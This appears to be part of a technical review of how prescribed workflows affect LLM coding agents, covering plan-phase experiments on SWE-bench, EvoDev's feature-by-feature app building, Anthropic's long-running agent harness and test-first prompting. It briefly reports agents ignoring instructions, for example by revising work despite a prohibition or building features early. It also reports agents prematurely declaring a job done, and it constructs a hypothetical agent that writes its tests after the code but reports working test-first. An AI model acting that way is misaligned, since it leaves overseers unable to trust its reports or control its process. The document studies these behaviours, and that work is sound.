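When the plan omitted the reproduction phase, GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small followed the remaining three phases closely, with phase compliance of 0.95 and 1.00 in their resolved runs. Phase fidelity was only 0.76 and 0.53, partly because both models still wrote some reproduction tests. But the three-phase plan apparently discouraged these tests, which the models had written more consistently with no plan at all. Their resolution rates also fell notably.

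The DeepSeek models rarely reproduced a bug under this plan, so their fidelity scores were at least 0.95. They also left out other phases, and they too resolved fewer issues than with the standard plan.

Removing the validation phase hurt GPT-5 mini's performance badly. The model normally uses test results to identify and revise bad patches, and without that phase it tended to submit too early. Devstral-small's performance dropped less than it had when the reproduction phase was removed. DeepSeek-V3's performance dropped only a little, which is consistent with its tendency to skip validation when it has no plan.

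The overall compliance scores for the two reduced plans show how little compliance with an incomplete plan has to do with success:

| Model | No reproduction, resolved runs | No reproduction, unresolved runs | No validation, resolved runs | No validation, unresolved runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.46 |
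| Devstral-small | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

Only DeepSeek-R1 shows a large gap, probably because many of its runs aborted. GPT-5 mini scored 0.88 for compliance with a plan that lowered its resolution rate, so a high compliance score doesn't show that a plan helped.

Agents resolved some issues only when given a reduced plan. After allowing for the repeated runs, Devstral-small resolved 19 issues with the no-validation plan that it did not resolve with the standard plan, GPT-5 mini resolved 7, DeepSeek-V3 resolved 5 and DeepSeek-R1 resolved 1. But the agents validated their patches in those runs anyway, so the missing instruction can hardly explain their success. Liu and colleagues attribute these cases to remaining randomness.

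### Whether a poor plan is worse than none

Liu and colleagues conclude that a bad, incomplete plan is worse than no plan. The strongest evidence comes from GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small, whose performance dropped little without a plan but clearly more with a plan that left out only the reproduction step.

DeepSeek-R1's results seem to provide the most dramatic support, but they are hard to interpret. With the no-reproduction plan, the model produced malformed tool calls on 349 issues, about 70 percent of the total. It wrote its requests as ordinary text instead of in the required format, so the harness couldn't carry them out and eventually ended the run. These runs are therefore weak evidence of whether the agent would have fixed the bugs under that plan.

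The same failure occurred on 413 issues when the researchers added a summary to the end of the standard plan. That plan had all four phases in the usual order, and a closing summary is harmless advice. Something about the changed prompt must have disturbed the model's tool use, whether or not the plan was good. Liu and colleagues describe this as the plan destabilising the model. Someone choosing a process would do better to treat it as a compatibility fault and fix it before comparing plans.

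DeepSeek-V3's results partly contradict the general claim. Its performance fell only slightly under the plan without validation and fell more with no plan, so for this model a flawed plan was apparently better than none. The experiment supports the narrower conclusion that a plan omitting a phase the model needs and would otherwise perform can be worse than no plan.

### Extra phases and a different order

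The plan with regression tests called for running the project's existing tests at the start and again at the end. GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small already ran such tests without being told to, and their resolution rates barely changed with the plan. GPT-5 mini followed the instruction to run the tests first, but Devstral-small explored the code before running the first round.

DeepSeek-V3 didn't have this habit, and the additional phases hurt its performance. Running a large test suite before reading any code fills the context window with output, much of it about missing packages or unrelated failures. The model then worked on setting up the test environment instead of finding the bug. Running existing tests is good engineering practice, so the problem was probably when the tests ran and how much output they produced, though the experiment didn't include a version with the tests only at the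 end.

Asking for a summary before submission made little difference, except with DeepSeek-R1. The agent has already finished the repair by then, so the extra work can't interfere with it. A team that needs a written record for reviewers can therefore request one with little risk, as long as the changed prompt doesn't make the model perform worse.

Under the reordered plan, the agent was supposed to patch the bug before writing the reproduction test. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 196 issues with this plan and 191 with the standard one. Two identical runs of this model disagreed on an average of 116 issues. If each disagreement were a coin toss, the two totals would typically differ by around 11 (the square root of 116), so a gain of five could easily be chance. On the issues with stable outcomes, the resolution rate was also nearly the same, at 38.0 percent with the reordered plan and 38.3 percent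 with the standard one.

The plan required patching straight after navigation, but Devstral-small kept reproducing the bug first, and its order compliance in resolved runs fell to 0.75. Liu and colleagues interpret this as agents preferring effective workflows to a prescribed order. A simpler interpretation is that Devstral-small followed the same order it uses without a plan, and that this order happened to be a good one. DeepSeek-V3 tended to patch straight after navigation, as required, but it also does this without a plan. There is therefore little sign that the instruction changed the order in which either model worked.

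Unless the labelling rules were changed for this setting, the compliance scores can rank an agent that ignored the reordered plan above one that followed it. Under the usual rules, any new test after the first edit counts as validation, so an agent that followed the reordered plan perfectly would appear to have skipped reproduction and would score 0.83. An agent that ignored the new order would score 0.91. Anyone who reorders a plan should check that the labels still fit.

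### A harder benchmark with few usable issues

SWE-bench Pro contains harder issues, from projects whose licences make it less likely that AI companies trained on them. Liu and colleagues started with its 266 Python issues, but the models resolved almost none of them, so the researchers kept only the 31 that at least one model had resolved under the standard plan.

On these 31 issues, plan compliance was 13 percent lower on average than on SWE-bench Verified. The DeepSeek models spent most of their effort alternating between reading and patching, and often did not reach validation. Most agents skipped reproduction. When agents checked a patch, they were more likely to use the project's existing tests than to write new ones.

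These results are a reason to expect lower compliance on difficult work, but the cause is unclear. The issues are harder and also less likely to be in the training data, and either difference could disrupt a familiar routine. The selection of issues also biases the comparison of resolution rates. Each of the 31 issues was resolved at least once under the standard plan, and some of those successes were surely luck, so any other plan starts at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would choose the issues by a rule that doesn't depend on the results of one of the plans.

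### Whether the results hold for stronger models

The four models are now well behind the best. DeepSeek-V3 resolved 38 percent of SWE-bench Verified under the standard plan, while *Harness Engineering for Software Engineering via Modular Executable Dev-Primitives* (2026) reports 97.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol in a specially designed harness. With only three percent of the issues left to resolve, this benchmark can hardly show whether a plan improves such a model's results. It could still show whether a bad plan harms them, or whether a plan changes the cost.

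Later studies test parts of the question, but none of those discussed here repeats the eight settings on a leading model from late 2026. *Lean4AgenticRL* (2026) comes closest in design. It compares a small model, Qwen-3.5-9B, in the Claude Code harness with and without a problem-specific workflow. The model resolved 44.0 percent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified with the workflow and 42.4 percent without it. This difference of eight issues out of 500 is no larger than the random variation in the experiment by Liu and colleagues. In the failed runs without the workflow, the agent often explored too little, missed the relevant files and misjudged the cause of the bug, as the DeepSeek models did without a plan.

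In *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents*, Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of plan, one that the model writes for itself and updates as it works. They compared runs with and without this planning for three sizes of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 and for Mistral-Medium-3.5, keeping the rest of the harness unchanged. Planning helped weaker models keep going long enough to attempt an edit, which raised both their success rates and their costs. For stronger models, it mainly cut redundant checks after the edit, so runs cost less while accuracy hardly changed. A prescribed process may have different effects, because the model can't choose steps that suit it. Even so, these results are a reason to measure cost as well as the share of tasks resolved when the model is strong.

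In the large comparison by Mehtiyev and Assunção, the harness's prompt influenced agents' tactics, but less so with stronger models. If that trend has continued, the standard plan may now help or hurt less. The comparison can't confirm this for current models, because the models it tested are mostly from 2025 or earlier.

Current models can follow a workflow without solving the task. *SWE-Team-Bench* (2026) tests teams of coding agents that have to follow a set workflow, for example to review code or approve a release. Claude Opus 5.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2 completed the workflow about equally often, in 47.2 and 53.2 percent of scenarios, but Opus 5.5 resolved 20.8 percent of the issues and DeepSeek-V3.2 only 13.6 percent. In the code-review scenarios, all three leading models completed the workflow at least 96 percent of the time, yet their success on the task ranged from 24 to 62 percent. There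 were no runs without the workflow, so these results don't measure how much it helped.

### Choosing what to prescribe

A sensible first step is to run the agent without a plan on a few dozen representative tasks and see which phases it skips. Instructions help most with those phases. Without a plan, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 tended to submit untested patches, and they benefited most from the standard plan.

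The plan should also mention important phases that the agent already performs. GPT-5 mini validates its patches without being told to, but a plan that listed the other phases and left out validation did serious harm. Teams that shorten a long context file by deleting whatever the agent "does anyway" should, in particular, compare results before and after the deletion.

The order of steps deserves more thought than most prompt writers give it. A step is useful early on if its result helps the agent with the next one. For example, a good reproduction test helps the agent locate a bug. Steps that produce a lot of output, such as running the full test suite, may work better after the agent has found the relevant code. Summaries and other documentation can go at the end.

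The plan should also let the agent skip steps that it can't do properly. For example, the instruction for reproducing a bug might read, "Write a test that fails because of the reported bug. If two attempts don't produce one, explain why and continue without it." This keeps the reproduction step where it helps and lets the agent avoid getting stuck in the loop of faulty tests that Liu and colleagues observed. The agent's explanation also helps a reviewer tell whether the omission was justified or careless. An exception like this would defeat the purpose of steps that exist for reasons other than fixing the bug, such as getting approval before changing billing code.

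More specific plans may help further. In *Self-Abstraction from Grounded Experience for Plan-Guided Policy Refinement* (2025), the agent first tries to fix the bug, then condenses that attempt into a short plan with its main steps and limitations, and finally tries again with the plan in its prompt. Salesforce reports that these plans improved results for five models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Part of the gain may come from what the agent learned about the bug on its first attempt rather than from having a plan. The method also requires the agent to do the task twice.

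No process can supply knowledge that the model lacks. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 issues that needed only small patches but that none of the 19 agents resolved. In one, saving and reloading a Matplotlib figure doubled its resolution each time on certain screens. The best agent found the right file in all 12 cases and edited it in 10, but it didn't understand how the parts of the program fitted together, and every patch was wrong.

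A team testing its own plan gets a much safer comparison from several runs per setting, spread over the same days for both settings, than from one run of each. Two identical runs of DeepSeek-V3 disagreed on about 23 percent of issues. At that rate, two runs on 50 issues would disagree on about 12, and a difference of six or seven resolved issues could be chance. The variation may be even larger in practice, because Liu and colleagues found statistically significant differences between runs of the same standard plan. The team should count runs that end in tool errors separately and choose tasks that the agent resolves some of the time, since tasks it always or never resolves can't show an improvement.

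## Feature-by-feature development, to-do lists and the model's own habits

The four-phase plan for fixing bugs covers a single repair. A developer who asks for a whole application also has to decide which parts the agent should build first and when it should move on to the next. EvoDev, a research system from late 2025, bases these decisions on feature-driven development, a method for human teams. The EvoDev paper reports that Claude models did not always follow the process.

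### Feature-driven development

In feature-driven development, a feature is a small function that a user would value and that a team can build within two weeks. The team first sketches an overall model of the software, then lists the features and orders them by priority and dependency. It then works on one feature at a time, designing it in detail before building it. The team can also group closely related features into a feature set and handle them as one unit.

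The main alternative is the waterfall method, in which the team finishes the whole design before writing any code. MetaGPT, the simulated software company described earlier, works this way. When a team works by feature, the designer can leave the details of search, for example, until login is built and they can see how it turned out. Working by feature also helps a coding agent because each round needs only part of the project in the context window. But it relies on the agent stopping at the end of each feature.

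### How EvoDev builds an app

*EvoDev* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) divides this method among several model instances with different roles. Program code calls the roles in a fixed order, and the model determines what happens within each one. The system starts from a plain-language description and an empty Android project. One of the test apps is a countdown timer with nine requirements.

A "business analyst" first rewrites the description as a short summary of the app and a list of everything a user can do with it. An "architect" then drafts the overall design, listing the essential pages, the main components on each page and the data the app must store. The design is deliberately coarse because nobody can foresee every detail at this point. Each component and data type gets an identifier so that later roles can refer to it consistently.

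Next, a "feature extractor" divides the requirements into features. One feature of the timer app is "Start a Timer". Its description covers what the user does on screen, what happens to the data, any rules such as default values, and the identifiers of the components involved. A "feature planner" then works out which features depend on which others. For example, starting a timer depends on creating one, so the feature for creating timers has to come first or at the same time.

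The planner then groups the features into at most four sets, each small enough for one round of work. If feature B depends on feature A, A must be in the same set as B or in an earlier one. The result is the feature map, a graph whose arrows run from each set to the sets that depend on it. The arrows never form a cycle, so there is at least one valid order of work.

Each set in the map includes its feature descriptions, the relevant parts of the design and, once the set has been implemented, a record of the changed files. For each set, a "chief programmer" reads this material for that set and the preceding ones, then writes a detailed design and a task list. A "programmer" writes the code and outputs a marker to signal that the set is complete. The harness then compiles the app. If compilation fails, the harness returns the errors, the programmer makes one fix, and the harness compiles again.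 Once the app compiles, the harness commits the code and moves on to the next set.

A successful build only means that the app compiles. EvoDev runs no tests, because in early trials the models had difficulty writing correct Android tests and couldn't distinguish errors in the app from errors in the test. A timer that compiles but never counts down would pass the build check.

### Fifteen apps and four raters

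Liu, Xu and colleagues chose 15 apps, from a colour picker with 8 requirements to a shooting game with 26. Four people tried every app on the same Android device without knowing which system had produced it. They rated each requirement 1 if the function was absent, 2 if mostly wrong, 3 if mostly right and 4 if fully correct. An app's completeness is the average of these ratings.

The main comparison used Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025:

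| System | Apps that compiled | Completeness (1 to 4) | Cost per app | Time per app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 11 of 15 | 2.27 | $4.38 | 12 minutes |
| Single agent | 14 of 15 | 3.07 | $1.56 | 9 minutes |
| EvoDev | 15 of 15 | 3.56 | $4.63 | 23 minutes |

Neither MetaGPT nor GPT-Engineer, another open-source agent, produced an app that compiled. For the small QR-code app, MetaGPT generated 47 files and more than 7,000 lines of code.

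In the paper's main result, EvoDev scores 56.8 percent higher than Claude Code. Part of this gap comes from failed builds, since an app that doesn't compile gets the minimum score of 1. Among apps that compiled, the average scores work out to about 2.7 for Claude Code, 3.2 for the single agent and 3.6 for EvoDev.

The single agent is the better comparison for judging the process, because it is EvoDev's own programmer role working on the entire app alone. Claude Code has a different system prompt and different tools, either of which could explain its lower score. EvoDev scored 0.49 points higher than the single agent.

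The gain varied widely between models. GPT-4.1 rose from 1.84 to 3.25 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 2.16 to 2.76. Qwen3-Coder rose only from 1.00 to 1.18, so a good process did not make up for its weakness in Android programming. Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute GPT-4.1's large gain partly to its ability to follow instructions. GPT-4.1 also had more room to improve than Claude Sonnet 4, because the apps GPT-4.1 built as a single agent nearly always compiled but mostly didn't work.

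The results don't show that the feature map helps most with the largest apps. On the three apps with 20 or more requirements, EvoDev raised Claude Sonnet 4's average score by only 0.07. Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest treating the shooting game as an outlier, since the models probably saw many such games in training. The average gain on the other two apps is 0.80. But from their averages, EvoDev's score on the game works out to about 1.9, much lower than the single agent's 3.3. Dividing the work into sets may make the result worse when a model can already write the program in one go.

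Claude Code's results don't show that to-do lists fail on complex projects either. All four of its failed builds were small or medium-sized apps. It wrote the shooting game, one of the three large apps, as a web page instead of an Android app, which met none of the requirements. If that game scored 1, Claude Code must have averaged about 3.9 on the other two large apps, slightly above EvoDev's 3.6. Two apps are far too few to show that Claude Code is better at large projects, but they don't suggest that it is worse.

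A revised version of the paper, *Towards Iterative End-to-End Software Development*, gives different figures in its abstract but reaches the same conclusion. The advantage over Claude Code is now 57.3 percent, and the gains over single agents range from 16.0 to 58.5 percent, compared with 16.0 to 76.6 percent in the first version.

### What the design and the feature map added

Liu, Xu and colleagues also ran Claude Sonnet 4 with the overall design but without the feature map, to separate the effects of the two. Completeness was 3.07 for the single agent, 3.29 with the design alone and 3.56 with both.

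The increase in average score from 3.07 to 3.29 coincides with one more app compiling. If the single agent's failed app had compiled and scored as well as its others, its average would have risen by about 0.15, so most of the design's apparent benefit could come from one app. The paper reports no repeated runs, so the same app might have compiled on a second attempt without any design.

The second step added the feature map and the set-by-set way of working at the same time, so it can't show whether the map itself was useful or whether stopping to compile after each part was enough. A third setting, with a plain numbered list of features built and compiled one at a time, would have helped answer this. It is also the simplest version for a team to try first.

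EvoDev roughly tripled the cost of an app with Claude Sonnet 4, from $1.56 to $4.63. With GPT-4.1, it added only 39 cents and produced a much larger gain. In points above the minimum score per dollar, EvoDev was about 50 percent more efficient than the single agent with GPT-4.1 but less than half as efficient with Claude Sonnet 4. For about the price of one EvoDev app, a team using Claude Sonnet 4 could have run the single agent three times and kept the best result. The experiment doesn't show which approach would have been better.

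### Where Claude models departed from the process

Liu, Xu and colleagues attribute the high cost to Claude Sonnet 4's way of working. They prompted the model to avoid revising its own work and to fix errors based on the build results, but it repeatedly reviewed and edited its work anyway.

To check this explanation, the researchers picked two apps at random, the shopping list and the countdown timer, and counted the rounds of development by hand. Claude Sonnet 4 took 12 rounds per feature and GPT-4.1 took 5. Both apps are among the simplest in the set, and two apps are too few to establish a typical ratio. The paper also doesn't define a round. Some rounds must be legitimate, because the process calls for a fix after every failed build.

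There was also no run without the instruction, so it is unclear whether the written prohibition reduced the habit, though it didn't stop it. Claude Sonnet 4 may have ignored the instruction completely, or it might otherwise have taken 20 rounds instead of 12.

The costs fit the researchers' account reasonably well. Claude Sonnet 4 was cheaper than Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a single agent but became much more expensive under EvoDev, as one would expect if it repeats a long review for each of up to four sets. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's cost rose by only about 40 percent, so the problem was not equally serious across Claude models.

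The second departure was that Claude models, after finishing a set, sometimes went on to write functions that the feature map had scheduled for a later set. Liu, Xu and colleagues don't report how often this happened. They suspect that training caused the revision habit, an explanation discussed in a later section.

Extra revision takes more time and money but can improve the code, and the researchers say it made Claude Sonnet 4's first attempts more accurate. In a process without tests, a model's review of its own work is the only check beyond compiling. It is not clear that the instruction against extra revision was a good one.

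Building features early undermines the process more directly. The next round starts from a plan in which the feature doesn't exist yet, so the agent may write it again or fit it to a design that the existing code doesn't match. It also makes feature-by-feature review harder, because the commit for one set of features then contains half-finished code from another.

EvoDev may have made this departure easier. Each set's description includes its interfaces with later sets, and the overall design outlines the whole app from the start. If the design for a shopping list already shows a delete button, it is natural to write the code for it now, even when deletion belongs to the next set. A prompt can reduce the ambiguity by specifying what to leave unfinished, for example "Show the delete button but leave it disabled. Do not write the deletion code in this round."

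### Claude Code's to-do list was not a departure

Claude Code served as a baseline in the EvoDev comparison. It received the requirements and an empty project, with no instruction to divide the work by feature, and followed its usual method of writing a linear to-do list and working through it. The result therefore doesn't show whether it would still work from such a list if told to develop feature by feature.

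Liu, Xu and colleagues suggest that Claude Code scored below their single agent because sequential development didn't suit the model. This is a guess, since they never ran Claude Code without its to-do list. The single agent had no feature map either, yet it scored higher at less than half the cost.

Lists and feature maps are also more alike than the comparison suggests. EvoDev builds its sets one after another, and the chief programmer writes a task list for each. What the items describe matters more than whether they are in a list. "Create all database tables, write all screens, connect them" divides an app into layers, and the user can't try anything until the last item is done. "Create a timer, start a timer, pause a timer" is just as linear, but each item produces something a person can test. When an agent writes a list, a developer can read the items to check whether it has abandoned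 the feature order.

### Lists that the harness demands

A harness can supply the tools for a to-do list and also require the model to write one, as the harness in the planning study by Fan and colleagues does. Its system prompt includes the rule "your FIRST action MUST be to call `update_plan`" for any task of about three steps or more. The `update_plan` tool stores the list. If the model hasn't made a list yet, a reminder on the first turn repeats the instruction. From then on, the harness shows the model its current list before every turn, and the model must keep exactly one item marked as in progress.

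A list in one of these runs is therefore no sign of the model's own habits. For the runs without planning, Fan and colleagues removed the tool, the instruction and the reminders. On SWE-bench Verified, the results were as follows:

| Model | Resolved without the list | Resolved with the list | Cost per task without | Cost per task with | Runs without any edit, no list | Runs without any edit, with list |
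|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% | 25.2% | $0.02 | $0.09 | 68.6% | 27.8% |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% | 44.0% | $0.25 | $0.34 | 15.6% | 24.4% |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% | 65.8% | $3.31 | $2.33 | 1.4% | 2.4% |
| Mistral-Medium-3.5 | 69.0% | 68.6% | $4.65 | $3.14 | 2.0% | 1.2% |

Only the smallest model's gain in resolved issues was statistically significant. The to-do list lengthened that model's median run from 5 turns to 40. The 120B model got no such benefit, and with the list it ended more runs without an edit and cost more.

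The list cut the 550B model's median run from 108 turns to 74, mostly by removing repeated checks after the edit. This suggests that a visible list with a last item can limit excessive checking, which may be relevant to the trouble with Claude Sonnet 4. But nobody has tested that on the EvoDev tasks, and checking a patch is not quite the same habit as rewriting it. The 550B model also resolved ten fewer issues with the list, which could be chance or could mean that some of the checks were worth making.

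Fan and colleagues measured how the to-do list affected results, but not whether the models worked in the order they had written down. The models also wrote the lists themselves and could change them at any time. A list fixed by a user could have different effects, especially if it contains steps the model would not choose.

The tools in a harness can affect how often a model revises its code. In the same study, the models worked either with special tools for reading and editing files or with shell commands alone. With the editing tools, the 550B model made 4.6 edits per task to files it had already changed. With the shell alone, it made 1.5 because it wrote larger pieces of code at once, and it resolved slightly more issues. All four models made fewer repeat edits with the shell alone, but Mistral-Medium-3.5 ended about a third of those runs without editing any file, and its resolution rate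 dropped from 68.6 to 45.4 percent.

EvoDev gave its programmer role tools for small edits, which may have encouraged many small revisions. The tools can't fully explain the revisions, since GPT-4.1 had the same ones and needed fewer than half as many rounds. Still, different tools are worth testing, as well as a stricter prompt, to reduce an agent's revisions.

### Feature lists in long runs

Anthropic's engineers adopted feature lists because of how their agents behaved without them. *Effective harnesses for long-running agents*, which the company published in November 2025, describes attempts to have Claude Opus 4.5 build a copy of the claude.ai website from a one-line request. The work was too long for one context window, so it continued over several sessions, each starting with no memory of the last.

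The agent tended to attempt the whole app at once. It often ran out of context in the middle of a feature and had to guess in the next session what the half-written code was for. Later in a project, it sometimes started a new session, found that a lot already worked, and declared the job done. Both habits were the model's defaults, not departures from a prescribed process, since the request didn't prescribe one. The first resembles the early building of features that Liu, Xu and colleagues saw under EvoDev.

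In Anthropic's solution, the first session writes a list of everything the app should do. For the claude.ai copy, the list contained more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing an answer. Each entry has steps for testing the feature and a pass/fail field, initially set to failing. Later sessions work on one feature at a time and end with a commit and a note in a progress file. Anthropic calls the first session an initializer agent and the later ones coding agents, but according to a footnote they differ only in their opening prompt.

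The list addresses both habits because the agent works on one entry per session instead of trying to do everything, and it can see how many entries still fail before deciding that the job is done. This works only if the agent marks entries accurately and leaves the rest of the list alone. According to a summary by the software company ZenML, the engineers chose JSON, a structured format, over an ordinary text document because the model was less likely to edit a JSON file wrongly.

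Anthropic gives no success rates with and without the list, and its demonstrations were all web applications, a limit VentureBeat also noted. Developers who commented on the company's later work liked the approach, but their comments don't measure its effect. InfoQ (2026) quotes one, Artem Bredikhin, who called structure the breakthrough and named feature specifications, enforced testing and steady commits.

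The later work is more informative about when feature order matters, because the engineer eventually removed that constraint. Anthropic first used a harness in which a planner wrote the specification, a generator built one feature at a time in "sprints", and an evaluator tried out the app after each sprint. From a one-sentence request for a video game maker, the planner planned 16 features across ten sprints. With Opus 4.5, the resulting app included a playable game. A single agent given the same request produced an editor with a wasteful layout and a rigid workflow, and its game didn't respond to the controls. The full harness cost more than 20 times as much as the single agent.

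When Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the sprints and let the generator build the entire specification in one stretch. The generator worked coherently for more than two hours on a music production program. The whole run took about four hours and cost $124. Anthropic concludes that the newer model no longer needed sprints.

That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. The model and the requested app changed along with the process, and the post doesn't describe a version of the music program built in sprints for comparison. The evaluator also found central features that appeared on screen but didn't work. Users couldn't drag clips along the timeline, and the recording button switched on and off without recording anything. A check after each feature would probably have caught the recording fault much earlier than the final check did.

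The engineer kept the planner because, without a specification, the generator started coding immediately and produced an app with fewer features. A feature list defines what the finished app must contain and divides the work into pieces. Opus 4.6 apparently still needed the list of requirements, though it no longer needed the work divided for it. A team that upgrades its model could likewise try letting the agent choose its own order while still checking the result against every entry on the list.

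### Giving the agent one request at a time

A user can also impose a feature order by holding back the later features, so that the agent can build them early only by guessing. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) compares this with giving the agent the whole specification at the start. Each model worked on the same 61 tasks, with the same final checks in every setting.

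When the models received the whole specification at the start, they completed 40.3 percent of the tasks on average. They completed 51.6 percent when the requirements arrived in successive messages, and 64.1 percent when the user also sent corrections. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in the comparison, went from 59.0 to 68.9 and then 72.1 percent. DeepSeek V4 Flash improved more, from 37.7 to 57.4 and then 70.5 percent.

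These results complicate the lesson from Opus 4.6, since even a much newer model did better when the work came in pieces. The smaller pieces may explain the improvement, but each new message also restarts an agent that had stopped, which gives it another chance to find a mistake. A fairer comparison would give the agent everything at the start and then send the same number of neutral messages, such as "Please continue". The last increase, from 51.6 to 64.1 percent, reflects corrections rather than feature order.

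Withholding requirements can also cause rework. An agent that hasn't been told that the timer app will later need several timers at once may store only one, and then have to rewrite that part. EvoDev's overall design is meant to prevent this, but it also reveals later features to the model. A reasonable compromise is to describe the data and pages that later features will need, but withhold their detailed behaviour until the agent is due to build them.

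Neither this benchmark nor EvoDev measures how often an agent obeys an instruction to build one feature at a time. A team can easily measure this on its own project by giving the agent the full feature list, telling it to stop after the first feature, and then trying the others in the app. Any that already work, even partly, were built early. Repeating the test without the instruction to stop shows how much difference the instruction makes.

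## Test-first and reproduce-first instructions

Test-driven development is easier to check than most prescribed processes because it leaves evidence a program can detect, namely a failing test run followed by a passing one. Reproducing a bug before fixing it leaves the same evidence.

### The red-green-refactor cycle

Test-driven development has three steps, called red, green and refactor. The first two are named after the colours many test tools use for failing and passing tests. In the red step, the programmer writes a test and runs it to see it fail. In the green step, they write just enough code to pass it. In the refactor step, they tidy the code and run the tests again to confirm that it still does the same thing.

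In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) wrote a strict version of the test-first cycle as a prompt. The agent may write production code only to make a failing test pass, and it may not change existing tests. It must also confirm that each new test fails "for the right reason", rather than because of a broken import or faulty set-up code.

For each piece of behaviour, a compliant trajectory therefore contains:

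- a new test, written before any edit to the code it covers
- a run in which this test fails because the behaviour is missing
- an edit to the code, followed by a run in which the test passes
- no change to the test between those runs that makes it easier to pass
- another test run after any refactoring

### A compliant run and two imitations

Suppose a shop's code has a function that totals an order, and a developer asks an agent to take 10 percent off orders of 100 euros or more, writing the tests first. An agent that follows this instruction writes a test that expects a 100-euro order to cost 90. It runs the test, which fails because the function returns 100. It then adds the discount and reruns the unchanged test along with the project's older tests, and they all pass. Finally, it moves the threshold and the rate into named constants and runs all the tests again.

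In another run, the agent starts with the pricing code and mistakenly gives the discount only to orders above 100 euros. It rereads its code, then writes tests checking that a 100-euro order costs 100 euros and a 200-euro order costs 180. Both pass the first time. The agent reports that it has added the discount with tests, and the commit contains the same two files as in the compliant run. Only the trajectory shows that the agent wrote the code first and that no test failed.

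An agent can also write the test first and still skip the red step. If the test misspells the name of the pricing module, it fails before it reaches the discount. If the agent then corrects the name and adds the discount before running the test again, the run shows a failure followed by a pass, but the test never failed because of the missing discount. A script that reads only exit codes, the numbers commands return to indicate success or failure, would accept this run, so it also has to read the error message.

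When the trajectory is unclear, an evaluator can partly reconstruct the red step. Mohsin and colleagues run the agent's test twice, once with the patch and once without it, and give no credit to a test that passes both times. Their system, which tries several repairs and uses the tests to choose between them, resolved 264 of 500 issues with this check and 237 without it. But the check can't establish whether the agent wrote the test before the patch. In the discount example, it would accept the late tests because the 200-euro test fails on the old code, and it would not catch the wrong expectation about 100-euro orders.

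Many of the test files that agents write can hardly fail. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) counted the statements in test files from five models. For every model, print statements outnumbered assertions, which raise an error if a value is wrong. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 print statements and 5 assertions per task. A script that only prints a value finishes without an error even if the value is wrong. The model can still read the output and notice the bug, but a program that checks only whether tests pass or fail will miss it.

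### Why the order matters

Tests written after the code tend to repeat its mistakes. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty solutions that five models had written to small programming tasks. They then had each model write tests both in the same conversation, after the faulty code, and in a new conversation with only the task description. The tests written after the code detected about 14 percent of the faults, while those written from the description alone detected about 25 percent, and all five models did better without the code.

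Neither the number of tests nor their code coverage explained the gap. Adding the task description to a prompt that already contained the code hardly helped, which suggests that the models took their tests' expected answers mainly from the code.

Even the better method missed three-quarters of the faults, although the researchers had deliberately picked hard-to-detect ones. The experiment included only wrong solutions, so it doesn't show how often the order matters in everyday work. The benefit may be smaller in bug fixing, because an agent that writes a reproduction test has usually read the faulty code already.

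### Having tests, working test-first and producing better code

*Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models*, a survey of 87 research records by Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026), helps separate three claims that reports on agents often conflate. An agent had tests if someone supplied them or it wrote some. It worked test-first if the trajectory shows a relevant test failing before the agent wrote the code. To show that working test-first improved the code, an evaluator needs to compare those runs with runs that used a different process.

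Most of the research doesn't involve the full cycle. Of the 56 records that the survey sorts by how they use tests, 35 use test results to guide the revision of existing code, and only 9 use a test to reproduce a failure. None of the 16 studies that the survey compares in detail has evidence of all three steps, though several concern other tasks, such as finding duplicate code. The counts are approximate because one AI-assisted process extracted the information, without a second independent reading.

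A model that is given tests doesn't always implement the behavior they specify. Liang and colleagues describe an experiment using pairs of test sets with the same inputs but expected outputs that followed two different rules. Qwen3.6-27B implemented either rule every time when the prompt explained it in words. When it had to infer the rule from the tests, it switched correctly in only about 61 percent of the pairs.

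The evidence that written test-driven skills improve results is very weak. With Claude Code and Claude Haiku 4.5, one such skill raised the pass rate from 21.4 to 28.6 percent and increased token use from 83,000 to 148,000 per task. Another, for a Java framework, lowered the pass rate from 80 to 70 percent and reduced token use. The first skill was tested on 14 tasks and the second on 10, so each change in pass rate is a difference of one task.

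### Asking for more tests or fewer

Chen and colleagues ran a much larger comparison. They asked two models that had room to write more tests to create at least one new test file per issue, and told two frequent test writers not to create any. Each model worked on all 500 issues of SWE-bench Verified with both the original and the revised prompt:

| Model | Instruction | Runs with a new test file | Issues resolved | Input tokens |
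|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 2.4% → 95.6% | 359 → 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 62.0% → 97.8% | 371 → 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 97.6% → 30.2% | 317 → 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 88.4% → 14.6% | 300 → 291 | −32.9% |

The two models asked to write tests nearly always did. Kimi K2 Thinking was told not to create test files but still did so in almost a third of its runs. It could be harder to stop a model from writing tests than to get it to write them, but different models received the two instructions.

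None of the changes in resolved issues was statistically significant. For GPT-5.2, 27 issues went from unresolved to resolved and another 27 went the other way, about what one would expect from repeating a run. The small losses for the two models told not to write tests could still be real, since the margin of error for Kimi K2 Thinking runs from 6.4 percentage points worse to 1.2 better. A team could reasonably accept or reject that risk in exchange for halving its input tokens.

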